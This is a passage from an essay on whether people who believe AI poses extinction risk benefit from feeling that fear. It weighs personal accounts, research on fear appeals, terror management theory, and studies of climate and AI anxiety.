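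The student gave several reasons why other people might fare better. He had a history of obsessive rumination, and other difficulties in his life had probably made him more vulnerable to depression. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He began to feel his own mortality at about the same time as the danger from AI. Either could have caused the depression, or the depression could have made both thoughts harder to bear.

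Carlsmith replied that how to handle gut feelings in practice and what they indicate about the truth are separate questions, and that both deserve attention. The student agreed in principle. He thought his views on AI safety had improved somewhat, but that feeling the danger had made him worse overall at forming true beliefs. Both could be true if he thought harder about AI but less clearly in general.

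Another reader suggested that the answer depends on a person's role. Someone pursuing an unusual idea may work better with more confidence than the evidence supports, while someone who advises others needs accurate estimates and has less freedom to adjust their feelings. A third reader knew other people whose mental health had suffered when they took in pessimistic beliefs about AI, and was unsure what to recommend because staying detached and fully feeling the danger both seemed bad. The student answered that some people shouldn't try to feel their beliefs, but that he wasn't telling anyone to change them.

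### Reasons to feel the danger more

Nora might forget about her 30% estimate for weeks at a time. Fear would bring it to mind without any effort, and might push her to do things she has been putting off. It could also make her think about specific dangers and what to do about them, as the student did when he re-examined his beliefs.

Feeling more could also make Nora more honest with herself. Yoshua Bengio avoided thinking about the risks while he felt good about his research, and a calm person may be doing the same without noticing. If Nora lets herself imagine the catastrophe and badly wants to stop imagining it, she has learned that her calm depended partly on not thinking about it.

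These benefits may not require lasting fear. A yearly reminder to review her plans could help her keep the estimate in mind, and one frightening evening might be enough to show her what she had been avoiding. The case for feeling more is strongest for someone who has tried these substitutes and still does nothing.

### Reasons to feel it less

About ten years ago, Nate Soares, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, wrote a series of posts as So8res arguing that people shouldn't let their mood follow the state of the world. He imagines that everyone has a "grim-o-meter" with several settings, which many people try to match to how bad things are. Someone who learns of an earthquake becomes a little grimmer, and may feel guilty if the grimness fades too soon.

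Soares thinks people can't make their mood track the state of the whole world. With billions of lives at stake, they would feel as grim as possible until humanity was safe. If they instead adjusted the scale so that ordinary world events made them more or less grim, their mood would swing with distant news that had little to do with their day. He thinks grimness is useful for getting through hard work immediately in front of them, and that they should relax when they can. In his view, they can look at the bad things in the world, feel a cold resolve, and then enjoy a picnic.

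This advice is compatible with facing terrible prospects, which Soares urges readers to do elsewhere in the series. He assumes that this won't lower their mood, which may be true of him but wasn't true of the student.

A mother in the effective altruism movement doubts that she could bring her feelings into line with her beliefs about AI risk. In a post written after *AI 2027* appeared, she says the scenario left her in tears, and that she can't bear the idea that her son might not reach adulthood. She was very upset when doctors told a friend's spouse that he had a condition with a 1% chance of killing him, and she isn't confident that the risk to humanity from advanced AI is even that low. She wants to keep learning about the risk in concrete terms but fears that she will break if she dwells on it for too long. She compares her approach to measuring the Sun's brightness with instruments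 instead of looking at it. She thinks her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness.

A father who lectures on global catastrophes replied with an old argument against worrying. If you can do something about a danger, you should do it, and if you can't, worrying won't help. But this assumes that people already know which kind of danger they face. Worry may make someone search for a solution that isn't obvious. The argument better suits someone who has already searched and is acting on what she found.

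There is some evidence that anxiety interferes with clear thinking. Tim Moran (2016) combined 177 samples and found that more anxious people did somewhat worse on tests of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that frightening Nora would make her reason badly, but it is consistent with what the student noticed.

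### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have spent decades testing fear appeals, messages that try to change what people do by showing them a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Overall, people who received the more frightening message were more persuaded than the comparison group by 0.29 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who received that message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

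| Comparison | d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal says that people can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Fear appeal says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Appeal for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Appeal for a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Audience not yet doing what the message recommends | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 150 |
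| Audience already doing it | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.54 | 30 |
| Highly frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

The last row suggests that a moderately frightening message works about as well as a terrifying one, though the interval is wide enough to allow a difference in either direction. If Nora's feelings work similarly, she could get most of the motivation from a modest amount of fear. But these studies varied the content of the messages, and fear was measured in only 71 of the 248 samples. A message can persuade people by giving them a reason to act, whether or not it frightens them.

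*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a more basic doubt, raised by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, about whether emotions directly cause behaviour at all. They suggest that emotions mainly help people learn. For example, a driver frightened after overtaking on a dangerous bend may resolve never to do it again. People can't learn from extinction in this way because nobody would survive it, but a frightening incident with a present-day AI system could teach a similar lesson.

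*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later analysis of 158 comparisons, found that fear appeals had an overall effect of 0.31. They worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18). Telling people that they were capable of the action made almost no difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). This analysis shares many studies with the earlier one, so their results aren't fully independent. Only one experiment varied these two kinds of reassurance separately, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

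A study of two messages about HIV shows how much it can matter whether a warning offers people a way to protect themselves. One message said that condoms could prevent infection, and the other said that infection was possible even with a condom. According to figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues, the fear appeal strengthened people's intentions to protect themselves when it came with the first message (0.76) and slightly weakened them when it came with the second (−0.19), though each figure comes from only 30 people. Warnings about AI often resemble the second message, because they describe an enormous danger and offer readers nothing that would clearly reduce it. This may partly explain why existential risk did poorly in tests of campaign messages.

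About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. Those about the environment or society had an effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. This might be because a person who changes her diet may protect herself, but she can't stop climate change or an AI takeover alone. However, messages about dental hygiene also had a small effect (0.10), even though brushing one's teeth works well. The topics also differed in other ways, so the low figure for the environment is a reason for caution about applying the average to AI, but it isn't an estimate of how well fear of AI would work.

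Even health researchers measure intentions more often than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got vaccinated against tetanus.

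### Avoiding a frightening thought

Fear can also make people turn away from whatever frightened them. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the topic, become hostile to whoever raised it, or protect themselves by forgetting the message or denying that the threat matters. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) also found that frightening messages can prompt defensive avoidance as well as useful action.

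People who are already anxious may be more likely to react this way. In two of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, frightening messages had a worse effect on participants with high anxiety (−0.68 and −0.14) than on those with low anxiety (−0.14 and 0.30). Both studies were small and decades old, but their results fit the student's suspicion that his experience wouldn't apply to everyone.

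Terror management theory offers a deeper explanation of avoidance, which is that people protect themselves from the thought of death by defending their culture's values and their own self-esteem. Suppose an engineer is proud of building AI. A warning that AI will kill everyone reminds her of death and threatens the source of her pride, so the theory predicts that she will defend her work even harder. Bengio also cited self-image when he explained his own delay, but not fear of death.

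Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory and found support for none. The prediction closest to the engineer's case was about messages against habits that give people self-esteem, such as tanning. Messages that mentioned death were less effective (−0.11) than those that didn't (0.48), as the theory predicts, but there were only 24 samples and the confidence intervals overlapped.

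The theory's wider record is also mixed. Brian Burke and colleagues (2010) reviewed 277 experiments and found that reminders of death had a fairly large average effect. But Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with about 1,550 participants, and could not reproduce its result. In the original, writing about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Supporters of the theory replied that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the results favoured the theory more when laboratories with smaller samples were left out. Until that dispute is settled, the theory is a weak basis for claiming that calm AI researchers are secretly defending themselves against the fear of death.

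Avoiding a thought isn't always harmful. Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson (2023) trained 120 people in 16 countries to stop thoughts about specific events as soon as they came to mind. Those who practised on events they feared later found them less vivid and less upsetting, and the thoughts didn't come back more strongly. The training lasted three days and dealt with personal fears, so the study doesn't show whether someone could suppress fear of AI for years without also neglecting the problem.

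### Distress and action on climate change

Climate change lets researchers study people who worry about a global danger over a long period. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. In 31 of the countries, people with more climate anxiety reported worse mental wellbeing. In 24 countries they also did more for the environment in their daily lives, but in only 12 did they take part in more environmental activism.

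Climate anxiety is therefore linked more consistently to distress than to action. The survey can't show which causes which. Anxiety may lead some people to act, while others may become anxious because their activism exposes them to bad news. The link with activism may also be weaker because protest is difficult or dangerous in some countries.

Action might also make anxiety easier to bear. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 students in the US and found that climate anxiety was more weakly linked to symptoms of depression among students who took part in collective action. They didn't find the same pattern for individual action, such as recycling. Working with others may protect people from despair, or people who are already depressed may be less likely to join groups.

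The sociologist Sherry Turkle sees a similarity with AI. She says in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that people sense something is deeply wrong but may feel that acting is futile, so their depression becomes diffuse.

### Distress about AI

Two therapists who treat anxiety say in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that more of their clients are anxious about AI, and one attributes much of this to uncertainty about jobs. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reports that about half the therapists at a workshop in Oregon said their clients raised existential worries about AI. A workshop on AI may attract therapists whose clients talk about it, so the share among therapists generally could be lower.

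The newspaper also interviewed a mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She says her mind tricks her into believing that constantly thinking about a danger will keep her safe. Her case suggests that strong emotional conviction doesn't always help people attend to a danger, since her thinking didn't lead to anything she could do about it.

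Most research on "AI anxiety" is about fears other than extinction. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses a common 21-item scale that covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its effects on society, and humanlike machines. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* describes the same four kinds. Someone who fears extinction but is comfortable using AI and has a secure job might get a low score, so a link between these scores and depression is weak evidence about fear of extinction.

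*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of members of the public in Saudi Arabia. Existential anxiety usually means unease about death and the meaning of life. AI could cause that unease by making someone's work seem pointless, even if they don't fear human extinction. Because the survey took place at a single time, it can't show whether AI caused the anxiety or anxious people worry about AI as they do about other things.

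The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* includes fear for humanity's survival as one of five categories. It suggests that media stories, warnings from prominent experts and a habit of interpreting uncertain events as catastrophes may reinforce the distress. That may be true of some people, but a doctor can't tell from the content of the fear whether it exaggerates the danger, because experts disagree about how large the danger is.

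Evidence about people who work on AI safety is even thinner. An organiser in Australia interviewed 35 people in technical AI safety and governance for about an hour each and found a tinge of sadness in many of the conversations. Someone who read the results was surprised by how many had answered "often" or "always" to questions about mental health. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether they were more distressed than people in other demanding jobs, or whether fear of extinction was the reason. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes harm to the mental health of red-teamers, who try to provoke AI systems into producing harmful material, but that harm comes from doing the work rather than from believing that AI will kill everyone.

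### Researchers who act and a public that doesn't

Fear appeals are most relevant to members of the public who have done nothing about AI and could take a single step, such as writing to a politician. The evidence suggests that a warning could persuade some of them to act, especially if it gave them reason to think the step would help. Fear appeals have a smaller effect on repeated actions, such as exercising regularly, than on one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, and a researcher who already works on AI safety needs to keep going for years.

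Fear might still help the researcher. Frightening messages worked about as well on people who were already doing what was recommended as on those who weren't. But these were mostly health messages, and the studies often measured attitudes or intentions. They don't show that years of fear would improve a researcher's work, and because they measure persuasion, they would miss harms such as the student's depression.

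The studies of climate anxiety are more relevant to the researcher because they cover longer-lasting feelings. They give her some reason to expect distress if she begins to feel the danger every day, and weaker reason to hope that working with others will ease the distress. They also suggest that widespread anxiety could lower the public's wellbeing without producing much political action.

Nora has options besides constant fear and no fear. She could read a realistic scenario when she has an important decision to make, then return to ordinary life. She could decide in advance what evidence would make her change jobs or give more money, so that acting on it wouldn't depend on her mood. Or she could leave her feelings alone and check once a year whether her plans still fit her estimate. Someone who often acts on beliefs she doesn't feel has less to gain from trying to become afraid than someone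 who acts only when frightened. Trying may be riskier for a person prone to obsessive rumination, who may not be able to stop once she has started.
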